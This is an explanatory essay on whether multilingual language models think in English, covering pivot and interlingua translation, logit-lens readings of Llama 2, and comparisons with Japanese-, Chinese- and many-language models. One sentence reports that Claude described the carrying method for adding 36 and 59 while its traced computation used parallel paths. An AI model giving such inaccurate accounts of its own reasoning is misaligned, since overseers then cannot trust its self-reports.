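# Do Language Models Think in English? Language-Independent Features in Multilingual Models

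## What it would mean for a model to think in English

A multilingual language model learns many languages from one body of training text and can continue text in any of them. Researchers want to know whether such a model handles each language separately or does most of its processing in one internal form and converts the result at the end. Many people assume that there is one internal form and that it is English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) quotes an Estonian news report's claim that the machine thinks in English and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

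*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, includes an example of why a model might seem to think in English. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model correctly answered 大 ("big"). But when the researchers converted the numbers in the model's middle layers into words, the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared beside the Chinese answer. The model may have translated the question into English, or it may have used a concept of largeness that belongs to no language, with "big" as the nearest available label.

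### From text to numbers and back

A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. The smallest Llama 2 has vectors of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers, and the largest has 80 layers. For each position, a layer computes a result from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's vector. The running total is called the residual stream.

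After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one row per token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector, which is large when the two point the same way. The model then raises *e* to each score and rescales the results to sum to one, giving the probability of each possible next token. Because the vector has the same length at every layer, a researcher can also apply the unembedding at an earlier layer. This method, the logit lens, is the simplest way to interpret a hidden state in terms of vocabulary tokens. The "big" in the Chinese example came from a related but more elaborate method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which interprets a state by its average effect on the words the model may produce now or later.

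Researchers can describe a model's activation vectors in terms of features rather than words. A feature is a direction in the space of these vectors that responds to one property of the input, such as smallness or being in French, and can affect the output. Individual neurons rarely correspond to such properties. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron. To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reproduce each activation vector as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many at once. They then label each dictionary entry by looking at the passages that activate it. If those passages have the same content in several languages,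 the entry is a language-independent feature.

English dominates the text that many models learn from. Wendler and colleagues note that it makes up 89.70% of Llama 2's training data, compared with 0.17% for German and 0.13% for Chinese. The corpus contains two trillion tokens, so even the Chinese portion comes to 2.6 billion.

### Pivot and interlingua in machine translation

Machine translation engineers faced a choice between internal forms long before there were language models. Translating directly among *n* languages takes *n*(*n* − 1) systems, or 9,900 for a hundred languages. Translating through one intermediate form takes only about 200, because each language needs one system to translate into that form and one to translate out of it. The intermediate form can be an existing language, usually English, which is called a pivot language, or a representation of meaning that belongs to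 no particular language, which is called an interlingua.

*Machine translation over fifty years* (Hutchins, 2001) traces the field's ancestry to the universal and philosophical languages of the seventeenth century. The modern version begins with *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), a memorandum by Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation that contains the ideas of both a pivot language and an interlingua. Weaver found it tempting to regard a Chinese book as an English book in "Chinese code", which makes English the pivot, since translating the book means deciphering it into English. Weaver then compared speakers of different languages to people shouting from tall closed towers, and suggested that they go down to the basement all the towers share, "the real but as yet undiscovered universal language", which would be an interlingua. The memorandum treats the first idea as a special case of the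 second, so the two have been mixed together from the start. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician to whom Weaver had put the plan in 1947, thought the boundaries of words in different languages too vague, and their connotations too extensive, for any mechanical scheme to look hopeful.

Groups in Cambridge, Milan, Moscow and Leningrad worked on interlinguas in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Hutchins, no American group did. The Leningrad team conceived its interlingua as a complete artificial language with its own morphology and syntax. GETALP's *History of GETA* records that a laboratory in Grenoble built a system around a hybrid "pivot language" and tested it on very large volumes of text.

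Ambiguity was a central difficulty. The survey *Machine Translation* points out that an interlingua has to serve every possible target language, so the system must resolve every ambiguity in the source before it can translate. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in the field who became its best-known critic, illustrated the problem with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A reader has to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens to tell that this pen is an enclosure. Many groups settled for the less demanding transfer approach, which converts an abstract representation of one language into an abstract representation of another. Interlinguas had a revival in the 1980s, when a project in Utrecht used a modified Esperanto as its intermediate language. Then IBM published results from a purely statistical system, part of what Hutchins (2014) describes as a major turning point for the field.

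The idea returned as something a network might learn without anyone designing it. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes single networks trained on several language pairs, with a token added to each input sentence to name the target language. The networks could then translate between languages never paired in training. One of them, trained on English–Portuguese and English–Spanish in both directions, translated Portuguese into Spanish with a score of 24.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Translating explicitly through English, with one system for each step, scored 30.91. For Spanish to Japanese, using a larger network, the direct route scored 9.14 and the route through English 18.00. Going through English gave better translations, but the networks could still translate to some extent without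 writing any English.

Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, had a network translate each into the other two languages, and plotted its internal vectors. The vectors clustered by meaning, regardless of language. In another network, the vectors for many Portuguese–Spanish translations, a pairing absent from its training, sat in a separate region, and those translations tended to be worse. The clean clusters are good evidence that the first network shared something across languages, but not that what it shared was independent of English, because every language pair in its training included English.

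### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

Nobody designs the intermediate form in a language model either. Three hypotheses describe what form training may have produced in the middle layers. They are limited to those layers because, whichever hypothesis is right, the first layers have to process tokens of the input language and the last layers have to choose tokens of the output language.

Separate processing means that the model handles Chinese prompts with components it uses only for Chinese, and French prompts with different ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this possibility as a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" running in parallel.

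A model that uses English as a pivot converts a Chinese prompt into a representation of English words, does the same computation it would do on the English version of the prompt, and converts the English result into Chinese.

A model that uses an interlingua converts the prompt into language-independent features, computes with them, and expresses the result in the language that other features specify. The interlingua may be closer to English than to Chinese without being English.

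| Evidence | Separate processing | English pivot | Interlingua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary readings on a Chinese prompt | Chinese words, or nothing legible | English words, for intermediate steps as well as for the answer | Words from whichever language lies nearest, which may be English |
| Feature overlap between translations | Hardly more than between unrelated texts | High, with the shared features standing for English words | High for every pair of languages, with the shared features tied to none |
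| Interventions | A concept copied from an English run does nothing sensible in a Chinese one | Changing the English word changes the Chinese answer; disabling English-only features ruins it | Concept and output language change independently; disabling English-only features does little harm |
| Training with little English | Other languages carry on as before | The pivot fails, or another dominant language takes over | Shared features form anyway, and any lean follows the new mix of languages |

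Llama 2's training data make fully separate processing of each language unlikely. A self-contained Chinese component would have had to learn everything from 2.6 billion tokens, while the English training data were nearly 700 times larger. Processing could still be partly separate, for example if a model used the same components for arithmetic in every language but separate ones for idioms.

The pivot and the interlingua are much harder to tell apart, because both predict that a Chinese sentence and its English translation produce similar states in the middle layers. Vocabulary readings add to the difficulty because they can only return tokens. Suppose that a vector for largeness belongs to no language, and that it scores 10 against the token "big" and 7 against 大. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the gap of 3 becomes odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of "big". The reading is therefore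 English, even though the vector points substantially towards both words. Training on 90% English text could easily produce such a gap. Wendler and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for Llama 2, in which the model works with concepts that are biased towards English. They add that English might still count as a pivot in a semantic sense, which is a looser use of the term.

Interventions can be ambiguous in the same way. If a researcher replaces the direction that reads as "big" with one that reads as "long", and the Chinese answer changes to match, the direction helped produce the answer. But it may represent either an English word or a concept with an English label.

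A more telling test uses a case where the two hypotheses predict different results. A pivot through English words would inherit the ambiguities of English. Weaver gives the example of "fast", which can mean rapid or motionless. Chinese has different words for the two, and a model that reduced either of them to the bare English word would have to recover the difference from context when producing Chinese, whereas an interlingua could keep the two meanings separate throughout. Researchers can also disable the features that respond only to English and check whether Chinese answers get worse. Or they can change the training text, as in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), which compares models trained on different ratios of English to other languages. A model trained without English cannot pivot through it but could still pivot through another dominant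 language, so a balanced mixture is a fairer test.

### Written words, decoded words and distinctions

"Thinking in English" also has several meanings, and a model can do it in one sense without doing it in the others. In the simplest sense, the model writes out its reasoning in English. Many models write intermediate steps before they answer, and readers can see that these steps may be in English even when the question is not. Sometimes the model is told to use English. Wendler and colleagues cite several methods that improve results in other languages by having a model translate the question into English first, or reason in English. But the written steps can be a poor guide to the computation that produced them. When Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, it found parallel paths, one estimating the sum and another determining its last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Claude instead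 described the standard method of carrying the one.

"Thinking in English" may instead mean that a model's hidden states decode to English words. The language of the decoded words is called the model's latent language. Researchers can only infer it using a probe, and different probes may give different results.

In the remaining sense, a model thinks in English if its concepts, whatever their labels, draw the same distinctions as English and come with the same assumptions. Wiener's worry about word boundaries concerns this sense. Even a model whose middle layers decoded entirely to Chinese characters could still draw the distinctions that English does.

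*What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the language of a decoded word differs from the culture whose assumptions it reflects. The study asked three models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school year begins. The answer is April, which Japanese writes as "fourth month". In Llama 2, the middle layers decoded to "September", when American schools typically start, then "April", then "nine", and the readings settled on 四, "four", only near the end. The "April" reading was therefore the Japanese answer in an English word. Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further training on text that was 90% Japanese, instead showed the American answer in a Japanese character, 九, "nine", just before the correct one. The American date did not appear at all in the readings from LLM-jp, a model trained from the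 start on equal parts of English and Japanese. All three models answered correctly, and a single question about a calendar is weak evidence about concepts in general.

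## Reading the middle layers of Llama 2

Most later work on latent language starts from *Do Llamas Work in English?*, by Wendler and colleagues at EPFL. They gave Llama 2 short prompts in languages other than English and converted the model's state after each layer into vocabulary scores, to see how likely the correct next word was in English and in the language the prompt called for. In the middle layers the English word was usually more likely, and the word in the right language overtook it only near the last layer. The Llama 2 models date from 2023 and were trained mostly on English, so the result may not hold for later models.

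### The logit lens

The researchers read the model's states with the logit lens, a method that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). If *h* is the residual-stream vector at one token position after a given layer, and W_U is the unembedding, the lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(*h*)).

The function norm is the rescaling the model applies just before the unembedding. It gives every vector the same length, about 90 in the largest Llama 2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the lens as setting to zero everything the remaining layers would add. A reading at layer 50 of an 80-layer model is therefore the prediction the model would make if layers 51 to 80 added nothing.

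As nostalgebraist noted, the lens would return nonsense if a model rotated its vectors at every layer, which it could do without changing its computation. This is unlikely because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

In GPT-2, an English-language model from OpenAI, the readings went from nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers to good guesses in the later ones. For a passage that broke off after "an aut", the lens gave "oreceptor" in the middle layers, and the model's final prediction was "oregressive". But nostalgebraist cautioned that the method reveals only some of what is going on. One test passage used the word "plasma" and then repeated the phrase leading up to it. The model correctly predicted "plasma"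 the second time, but the word appeared in the readings only in the very last layers. The model must have carried the word to those layers in a form the lens did not detect.

Belrose and colleagues found more serious problems in other models. In BLOOM, an open multilingual model, the lens often returned the input token instead of a plausible next one in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured certain tokens regardless of context. The lens's average prediction differed from the final layer's average prediction by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, whereas the final predictions of a small and a large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits. If the lens had a similar bias in Llama 2 and the favoured tokens were English, it would rank "flower" above 花 when the two were close. But a bias that ignores context could not explain why the lens ranks "flower" above thousands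 of other English tokens just when the answer is 花.

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It learns a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Wendler and colleagues decided against it because, when the final prediction is Chinese, the correction learns to turn whatever the middle layers hold into Chinese, which would hide any English stage.

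### Prompts with one obvious answer

Many of the tokens the lens returns do not belong to a single language. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore designed prompts whose next word is obvious and reveals its language. Because they knew the answer in advance, they could look up its English equivalent and ignore any other English token that scored well. They preferred single-token answers because the lens predicts only the next token, so it would show only the first piece of a word made of several tokens.

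They used three tasks:

- **Translation.** The prompt lists four French words, each with its Chinese translation, and then a fifth French word, *fleur* ("flower"), followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The model has to supply 花. No English appears anywhere in the prompt.
- **Repetition.** The layout is the same, but each line gives a Chinese word twice, so the model only has to copy.
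- **Cloze.** After two solved examples, the model has to fill the gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and the researchers translated them into the other languages.

Chinese was the cleanest case, because many Chinese words are single tokens and the script puts no spaces between words. The researchers searched Llama 2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, that also had a single-token English translation, and worked with 139 of them. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian with DeepL and dropped any word that could begin with the same token as its English equivalent, as French *photographier* does with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. They allowed multi-token words in these languages because only 55% of the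 French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian are single tokens, and excluding the rest would have made the lists too short.

A word can also begin in more than one way. Llama 2 can write 花 as one token or as three tokens that stand for the bytes of its computer encoding, and it can spell "flower" out from smaller pieces. The researchers therefore added up the probability of every token that could come first:

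P(language) = sum of P(next token = *t*) over all *t* in Start(*w*),

where *w* is the answer in that language and Start(*w*) is the set of tokens that can begin it. For 花 the set contains the character itself and the first of its three bytes. For "flower" it contains "f", "fl" and "flow", and also "f", "fl", "flo", "flow" and "flower" with a space in front. The two sums need not add up to one, because other tokens take the rest of the probability.

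This count can overstate the probability of both languages. The token "f" could begin "fire" or *fleur*, and the first byte of 花 is also the first byte of thousands of other characters. The count can also understate the probability, because it recognises only one translation per word. French has *magasin*, *boutique* and *commerce* for "shop", but only probability on the listed word would count as French.

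### From *fleur* to 花

The researchers ran the tasks on all three sizes of Llama 2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers. They took the readings at the prompt's last token, the opening quotation mark, where the model predicts the start of the answer. For *fleur*, the early layers gave no sensible word, the intermediate layers gave "flower", and the last layer gave 花. Because the readings come from that position, "flower" is an early version of the answer rather than a translation attached to the word *fleur* a few tokens back.

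The averages show the same sequence. Over 353 prompts that asked for a translation from German, French or Russian into Chinese, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose steeply and then began to decline. The Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook the English word's, and rose sharply over the last five layers. The pattern held for all three model sizes and for the 139 Chinese cloze prompts. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers put the start of the English stage at layer 41 and the change to Chinese at layer 71. The second boundary is approximate. In EPFL's *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, Robert West, one of the four researchers, says Chinese becomes likelier than English only four or five layers from the end.

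To see more than two words at a time, Wendler and colleagues mapped tokens and states together, placing each state close to the tokens to which the logit lens assigns high probability. On the map for German-to-Chinese translation, the English words formed one cluster and the Chinese words another, and the path of each prompt passed through the English cluster before it reached the Chinese one. This suggests that a middle-layer state raises the probability of English words in general, as well as the probability of the correct English word. Because the map's distances come from the logit lens, the map is not independent evidence of a detour through English.

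The repetition task gave the oddest results. Copying a word doesn't require translating it, yet for German, French and Russian, the probability of the English equivalent still rose first. The researchers suggest that the model has to process the meaning of the prompt before it can identify the task as copying. In Chinese, the probability of the word itself rose alongside that of its English equivalent or faster. The researchers suggest this may be because all the Chinese words have their own token, whereas many of the European ones do not, and the model may rely less on English where a language has its own tokens.

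Their own results for Estonian show that the number of tokens per word cannot be the whole explanation. Only one of their 99 Estonian words is a single token, so Estonian should have shown a strong detour. Instead, it behaved much like Chinese, and in the smallest model the Estonian word was already ahead of the English one in the intermediate layers. When the model had to translate into Estonian, the usual order returned, with English in the middle layers and Estonian at the end, so the type of task also affects the readings.

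### Entropy and token energy

The researchers also measured the entropy of the whole prediction, since the probabilities of two words reveal little about the rest of it. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and high when it is spread over many. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is about 15 bits. In the first half of the layers, entropy was around 14 bits, roughly equivalent to an even choice among 16,000 tokens. It fell sharply where the probability of English rose, to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens. It then stayed low, apart from a slight rebound while probability moved from English to Chinese. The English readings are therefore confident predictions rather than small peaks in a spread-out distribution.

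The remaining measurement concerns geometry. A token's score depends only on the part of the state that points along that token's row in the unembedding. A state can also have components at right angles to most rows. These have little effect on an immediate prediction, but later layers can still read them. To estimate how much of a state bears on the immediate prediction, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy, *E*(*h*):

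*E*(*h*)² = (average squared cosine between *h* and the token rows) / (average squared cosine among the token rows themselves).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A state has an energy of 100% when it lies as close to the token rows as a typical token does. In the largest model, the energy stayed near 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. Squaring the energy gives the ratio of a state's average squared cosine to a token's, so 20% means a ratio of only 4%, and 30% means 9%.

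| Layers (70-billion model) | Entropy | Token energy | Likelier answer | What the layers do, according to Wendler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither | Combine tokens into words and larger units of meaning |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English | Work with concepts |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese | Choose a word in the target language |

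The idea of a separate region for tokens is a simplification, because the rows of the unembedding span all 8,192 dimensions of the largest model, so every direction has some effect on the scores. But the rows are spread unevenly. The quarter of directions that capture the most variation among the rows account for half of it, and the top 54% account for four-fifths. A state can therefore vary in many directions with only a small effect on the prediction.

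### A concept space closer to English

The low entropy and low token energy of layers 41 to 70 seem to conflict, because the lens gives a confident English prediction from states that mostly point away from the tokens. Wendler and colleagues propose that these layers work in a "concept space". In their account, a state represents the concept of a flower together with much else, such as the context and the language that the answer should be in. The state lies closer to the words for that concept than to other words, so the entropy is low. Most of the state is not about the next word, so the energy is also low. Among the words for the concept, the English one lies closest because the training data contained so much English. The last layers then discard what is no longer needed and turn the state towards a Chinese word, which raises the energy.

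The researchers illustrate this with a globe. The tokens lie around the equator, with English words on the left and Chinese words on the right, and the vertical direction represents context and other information. A state starts at the north pole, where no token scores well. It moves down towards the concept of sweetness, where "sweet" happens to be the nearest word, then along the equator to 甜, the Chinese word for "sweet".

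They prefer this account to a literal English pivot, in which the model would in effect restart its processing from English words. The timing of the rise in token energy somewhat supports this. Token energy rises when the model settles on a Chinese word at the end. If the model had settled on an English word in the same way around layer 50, we would expect token energy to rise there too, but it doesn't.

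A small constructed example shows how a state with nothing English in it can still produce an English reading. The numbers are invented, the vocabulary has only two tokens, and the example leaves out the rescaling step. The vectors have three components: one for the concept of a flower, one for English and one for Chinese. The unembedding rows are

- "flower" = (1.2, 0.3, 0)
- 花 = (1, 0, 1)

The row for "flower" has the larger concept component, which represents the effect of training mostly on English. The state (2, 0, 0) contains the concept and no language. The score of "flower" is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, and that of 花 is 2 × 1 = 2.0. The softmax turns this gap of 0.4 into a probability of about 60% for "flower", so the lens returns English even though the English component of the state is zero. If a later layer adds a Chinese component, the state becomes (2, 0, 1). The score of "flower" is still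 2.4, but that of 花 rises to 3.0, and the reading changes to 花 with about 65%. The model reaches the Chinese answer by adding a language to the concept, without translating from English.

A state that really does contain English gives nearly the same reading:

| State (concept, English, Chinese) | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 2.4 | 2.0 | "flower", 60% |
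| (2, 1, 0) | 2.7 | 2.0 | "flower", 67% |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2.4 | 3.0 | 花, 65% |

Neither the reading nor the token energy distinguishes the first state from the second. Suppose the vectors have a fourth component for context, which is zero in both token rows and 4 in both states. The scores stay the same, but the states now point mostly away from the tokens. The average squared cosine with the two rows falls from 0.72 to 0.14 for the state without English, and it is 0.16 for the state with English. Low energy therefore shows that a state contains much besides the next word, but not whether the part concerned with the next word is an English word or a concept.

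The measurements are therefore consistent with the concept space but do not rule out an English pivot. They are evidence against a crude version of the pivot, in which a middle-layer state is little more than an English word yet to be translated, and weaker evidence against a version in which the model holds the English word alongside a lot of context. Wendler and colleagues present the concept space as an interpretation and acknowledge that they know little about its structure.

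### Single words, one model family and no intervention

The experiments used single words in very simple tasks. The researchers chose words that have a token in both Chinese and English and that translate easily, such as "mountain", "snow" and "flower". Languages differ least in words like these, so the study could not show whether the model separates meanings in the same way as English. An ambiguous word like Weaver's "fast" would have been a harder test.

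The tasks also have single-word answers and no intermediate steps, and the only English the researchers looked for was the English version of the answer. The study therefore could not test whether English also appears for intermediate steps, as the pivot hypothesis predicts.

The main results come from the Llama 2 family. Mistral-7B, which is outside that family, showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a quirk of Llama 2. But this check does not show what happens in a model trained on a more even mix of languages. The choice of probe also matters. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that a probe based on the geometry of the states gave less weight to English than the logit lens did.

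Finally, the researchers observed the model's states without changing them, so their results do not show that the model uses the English word to find the Chinese one, even though the English word becomes likely first. In the constructed example, "flower" scores well only because its row points partly along the concept, and nothing in the later computation depends on that score. Testing whether Llama 2 works the same way requires changing a middle-layer state and seeing what happens to the answer, which several of the same researchers later did in *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024).

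## Results with other models and other probes

The logit lens could be finding English in Llama 2 because nine-tenths of the model's training data were English, or because the lens can only return tokens and may favour some of them. Researchers have tested the first explanation by applying the lens to models with other training data, and the second by applying other probes to the same hidden states. Both the data and the probe matter. A model trained on equal parts of English and Japanese shows hardly any English in its intermediate layers when it answers in Japanese, and one probe can classify a hidden state as English while another classifies the same state as a different language.

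### Models trained on more Japanese or Chinese

Zhong and colleagues, who asked three models in which month the Japanese school year begins, chose those models because their training data differ so much:

| Model | English | Japanese | Other | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 2,000 billion |
| Swallow (further training of Llama 2) | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100 billion |
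| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 0% | 300 billion |

Swallow's developers started with Llama 2 and trained it on more data. Across both stages of training, the model learned from about 1,800 billion tokens of English and 92 billion of Japanese, a ratio of about 20 to 1. LLM-jp learned from 150 billion tokens of each language.

The researchers gave each model Japanese sentences with a missing word and tracked the probability of the answer in Japanese and English. Llama 2's middle layers decoded to English, while Swallow's decoded to a mixture of the two languages, with English usually more probable. LLM-jp's middle layers showed hardly any English. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, reports the same result for a task in which the model only had to repeat a Japanese word. So a model trained on as much English as Japanese can produce a Japanese answer without English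 words appearing in its middle layers. Japanese made up less than a twentieth of Swallow's total training data, so its results suggest that recent training has more influence than its share of the data would imply.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Chinese, French and Arabic in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* For each language, they tested one model further trained from an English-centred model and one trained from the start on a more even mixture of languages. They scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens, whereas Wendler and colleagues counted only the first token. Multiplying reduces how much a token that could begin many words adds to a language's score. But it also lowers the scores of words that the tokenizer splits, since three tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give only 0.51.

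Most models made by further training an English-centred model still decoded mainly to English, with some of the new language mixed in. Models trained on even mixtures of languages decoded mainly to their own language, except that Lucie, a French model, sometimes decoded more to English. The researchers attribute this to words that exist in both languages. The Arabic results are less reliable because GPT-4 translated the words and the researchers could not fully check the translations.

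Translation between two other languages is a better test, because the task doesn't require English or the language the model specializes in. When the task was to translate French *préparation* into Chinese 准备, Llama 2's middle layers decoded to the English fragment "prepar", LLM-jp's to the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow's to both. Across language pairs, Japanese became more likely and English less likely when the source or target was closer to Japanese. In the models trained on even mixtures of languages, the probability tended to move in steps, from a language like the source to a language like the target and then to the target itself. The researchers call this a "probabilistic cascade".

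A fixed pivot would not depend on the input or output language. We would expect the cascade from an interlingua whose states decode to the nearest well-learned word, although a model with two pivots could also produce it. Shared characters may explain some of the Japanese readings. The researchers used only words that Chinese and Japanese write differently, but some of these, such as 音乐 and 音楽 ("music"), still begin with the same character.

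The same study tested the models on 49 questions whose answers depend on the country. Each model first answered them in English about the United States and in Japanese about Japan. The researchers then asked in Japanese about "our country" and tracked the two answers through the layers. Llama 2 favoured the American answer in most of the middle layers, while the Japanese-specialised models favoured the Japanese answer much earlier. For the official language of "our country", Llama 2's final answer was 英語 ("English"). When asked in English, all three models favoured the American answer.

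In these curves, however, a preference for American facts looks the same as a preference for English words, because the American answer was an English word and the Japanese answer was a Japanese word. A layer that held the Japanese fact in English, as Llama 2 did with "April", would count towards neither answer.

A language other than English can play the role that English plays in Llama 2. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia through several models. To assign a language to each state, they estimated from web text how typical every token is of each language, then averaged these estimates over the whole logit-lens reading. In the middle layers, Chinese sentences gave mostly English readings in Llama 2 and Llama 3, while English sentences gave mostly Chinese readings in Baichuan-2. The researchers class Baichuan-2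 as Chinese-dominant, although its developers have not disclosed the exact proportions of languages in its training data.

In BLOOM, whose training data are relatively balanced, no language dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. This result is hard to interpret by itself, because Belrose and colleagues had already found that the logit lens works poorly in BLOOM. But Wu and colleagues also compared the states directly, using 5,260 Chinese sentences and their English translations. In all four models, including BLOOM, a sentence and its translation had more similar states than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. BLOOM seems to represent Chinese and English sentences in a shared way that the logit lens cannot decode into English words.

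### A model trained on 23 languages

Training on a balanced mixture of many languages reduces the English readings but does not remove them. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere built for 23 languages, with Llama 3.1, for which only about 8% of the training tokens were multilingual, and with a version of Llama 2 adapted to Chinese. The models translated single words among 13 languages, with five examples in each prompt.

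When translating from English to Chinese, Llama 3.1 decoded to English until the final layers, while the Chinese-adapted model decoded to Chinese in most layers. Aya decoded to several languages between layers 20 and 27 of its 32, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. To compare the models over 54 translation tasks, the researchers measured the area under each language's probability curve. Aya differed significantly from Llama 3.1 for eight of the 13 languages. The output language also mattered more than the input language, affecting the curves of 12 languages rather than seven.

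English still had the highest probability in Aya's readings. In the English-to-Chinese example, the English prompt is enough to explain this without a pivot. The Japanese readings are also open to doubt because, as the researchers acknowledge, some Chinese and Japanese tokens probably still overlap in their data. The Chinese and Japanese words for "heart", 心脏 and 心臓, for example, begin with the same character.

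The researchers also searched Aya for neurons that distinguish text mixing two languages from other text, and found the strongest ones mainly in layers 27 to 31. This would fit the idea that the language is determined only in the last layers, but they caution that these neurons may respond to mixing rather than to a particular language.

### From single words to whole sentences

Most of these tests require a single word with one right answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) instead had four models continue sentences freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They argue that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English, regardless of the input and output languages.

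In one example, Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly over the water. The logit lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalents before *du* and *le*. To measure this more widely, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences and collected the English words the lens returned for each word. GPT-4o chose the closest English word and graded the match from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a word as "routed" through English if its grade was 4 or 5.

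| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words routed through English | Tokens per Mandarin word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 3.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% | 1.47 |

Models trained on more languages routed fewer words through English. Wendler and colleagues suggested that a model may rely less on English when a language has its own tokens. The last column, which the researchers calculated for the target words in their dataset, shows that Gemma splits Mandarin words least. But Gemma also routes them through English most, so the tokenizer cannot be the main cause of the differences between these models.

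The percentages may be too high, partly because the grading was lenient. One example in GPT-4o's instructions accepts "how" as a match for the Dutch *waarop* ("on which"). The researchers also searched only for English equivalents, so a word that decoded to both English and Spanish before French would count as routed through English.

The difference between kinds of words is more informative than the totals. Nouns and verbs often decoded to English first, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions and articles rarely did. If a model composed an English sentence and then translated it, "of the" should appear before the French *du*. It seems more likely that the middle layers determine what the sentence is about, with English words as the nearest labels, and that the model forms the grammar in the output language. Schut and colleagues likewise conclude that only content words, such as nouns and verbs,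 go through an English-centred space.

They also suggest that models may plan ahead in English. When Llama 3.1 continued a Dutch sentence beginning *Ze telen hun eigen* ("They grow their own"), "growing" appeared in the readings several tokens before the model wrote *kweken*, another verb for growing. But "growing" could instead reflect *telen*, which means the same thing and was already in the prompt.

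English readings also appear when models process text written by people. When Wu and colleagues gave Llama 3 a thousand Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next token was more likely than the actual token from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. The pattern may extend to newer models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the internal predictions of such models develop in much the same way in every language and broadly match those for English.

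### Tracing facts and steering with English words

Schut and colleagues also changed the models' internal states using causal tracing, with prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" in English, German, Dutch and French. They added noise to the vectors for the country's name until the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original vector at one position and layer at a time and measured how much of the probability of "Ottawa" returned. Similar layers mattered in all four languages. This is evidence against fully separate processing, although two languages could use the same layers for different contents.

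The researchers then blended the states for the same question in two languages:

α *h*(Dutch question) + (1 − α) *h*(English question).

If each state is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for its language, blending states from two languages changes only the language part. This fits the results, in which accuracy generally stayed between the levels for the two languages while the language of the answer changed. The models were more likely to answer in English, but this could reflect a bias in their output rather than how they store the fact.

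In their main intervention, Schut and colleagues used a steering vector, the difference between a model's average states for two sets of sentences. To steer towards love, for example, they subtracted the states for sentences about hate from those for sentences about love. They added a multiple of this vector to the model's state while it was writing, along with a second vector that set the output language. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and the text did not collapse into stuttering. English vectors worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue that in a universal space, vectors from every language would work equally well.

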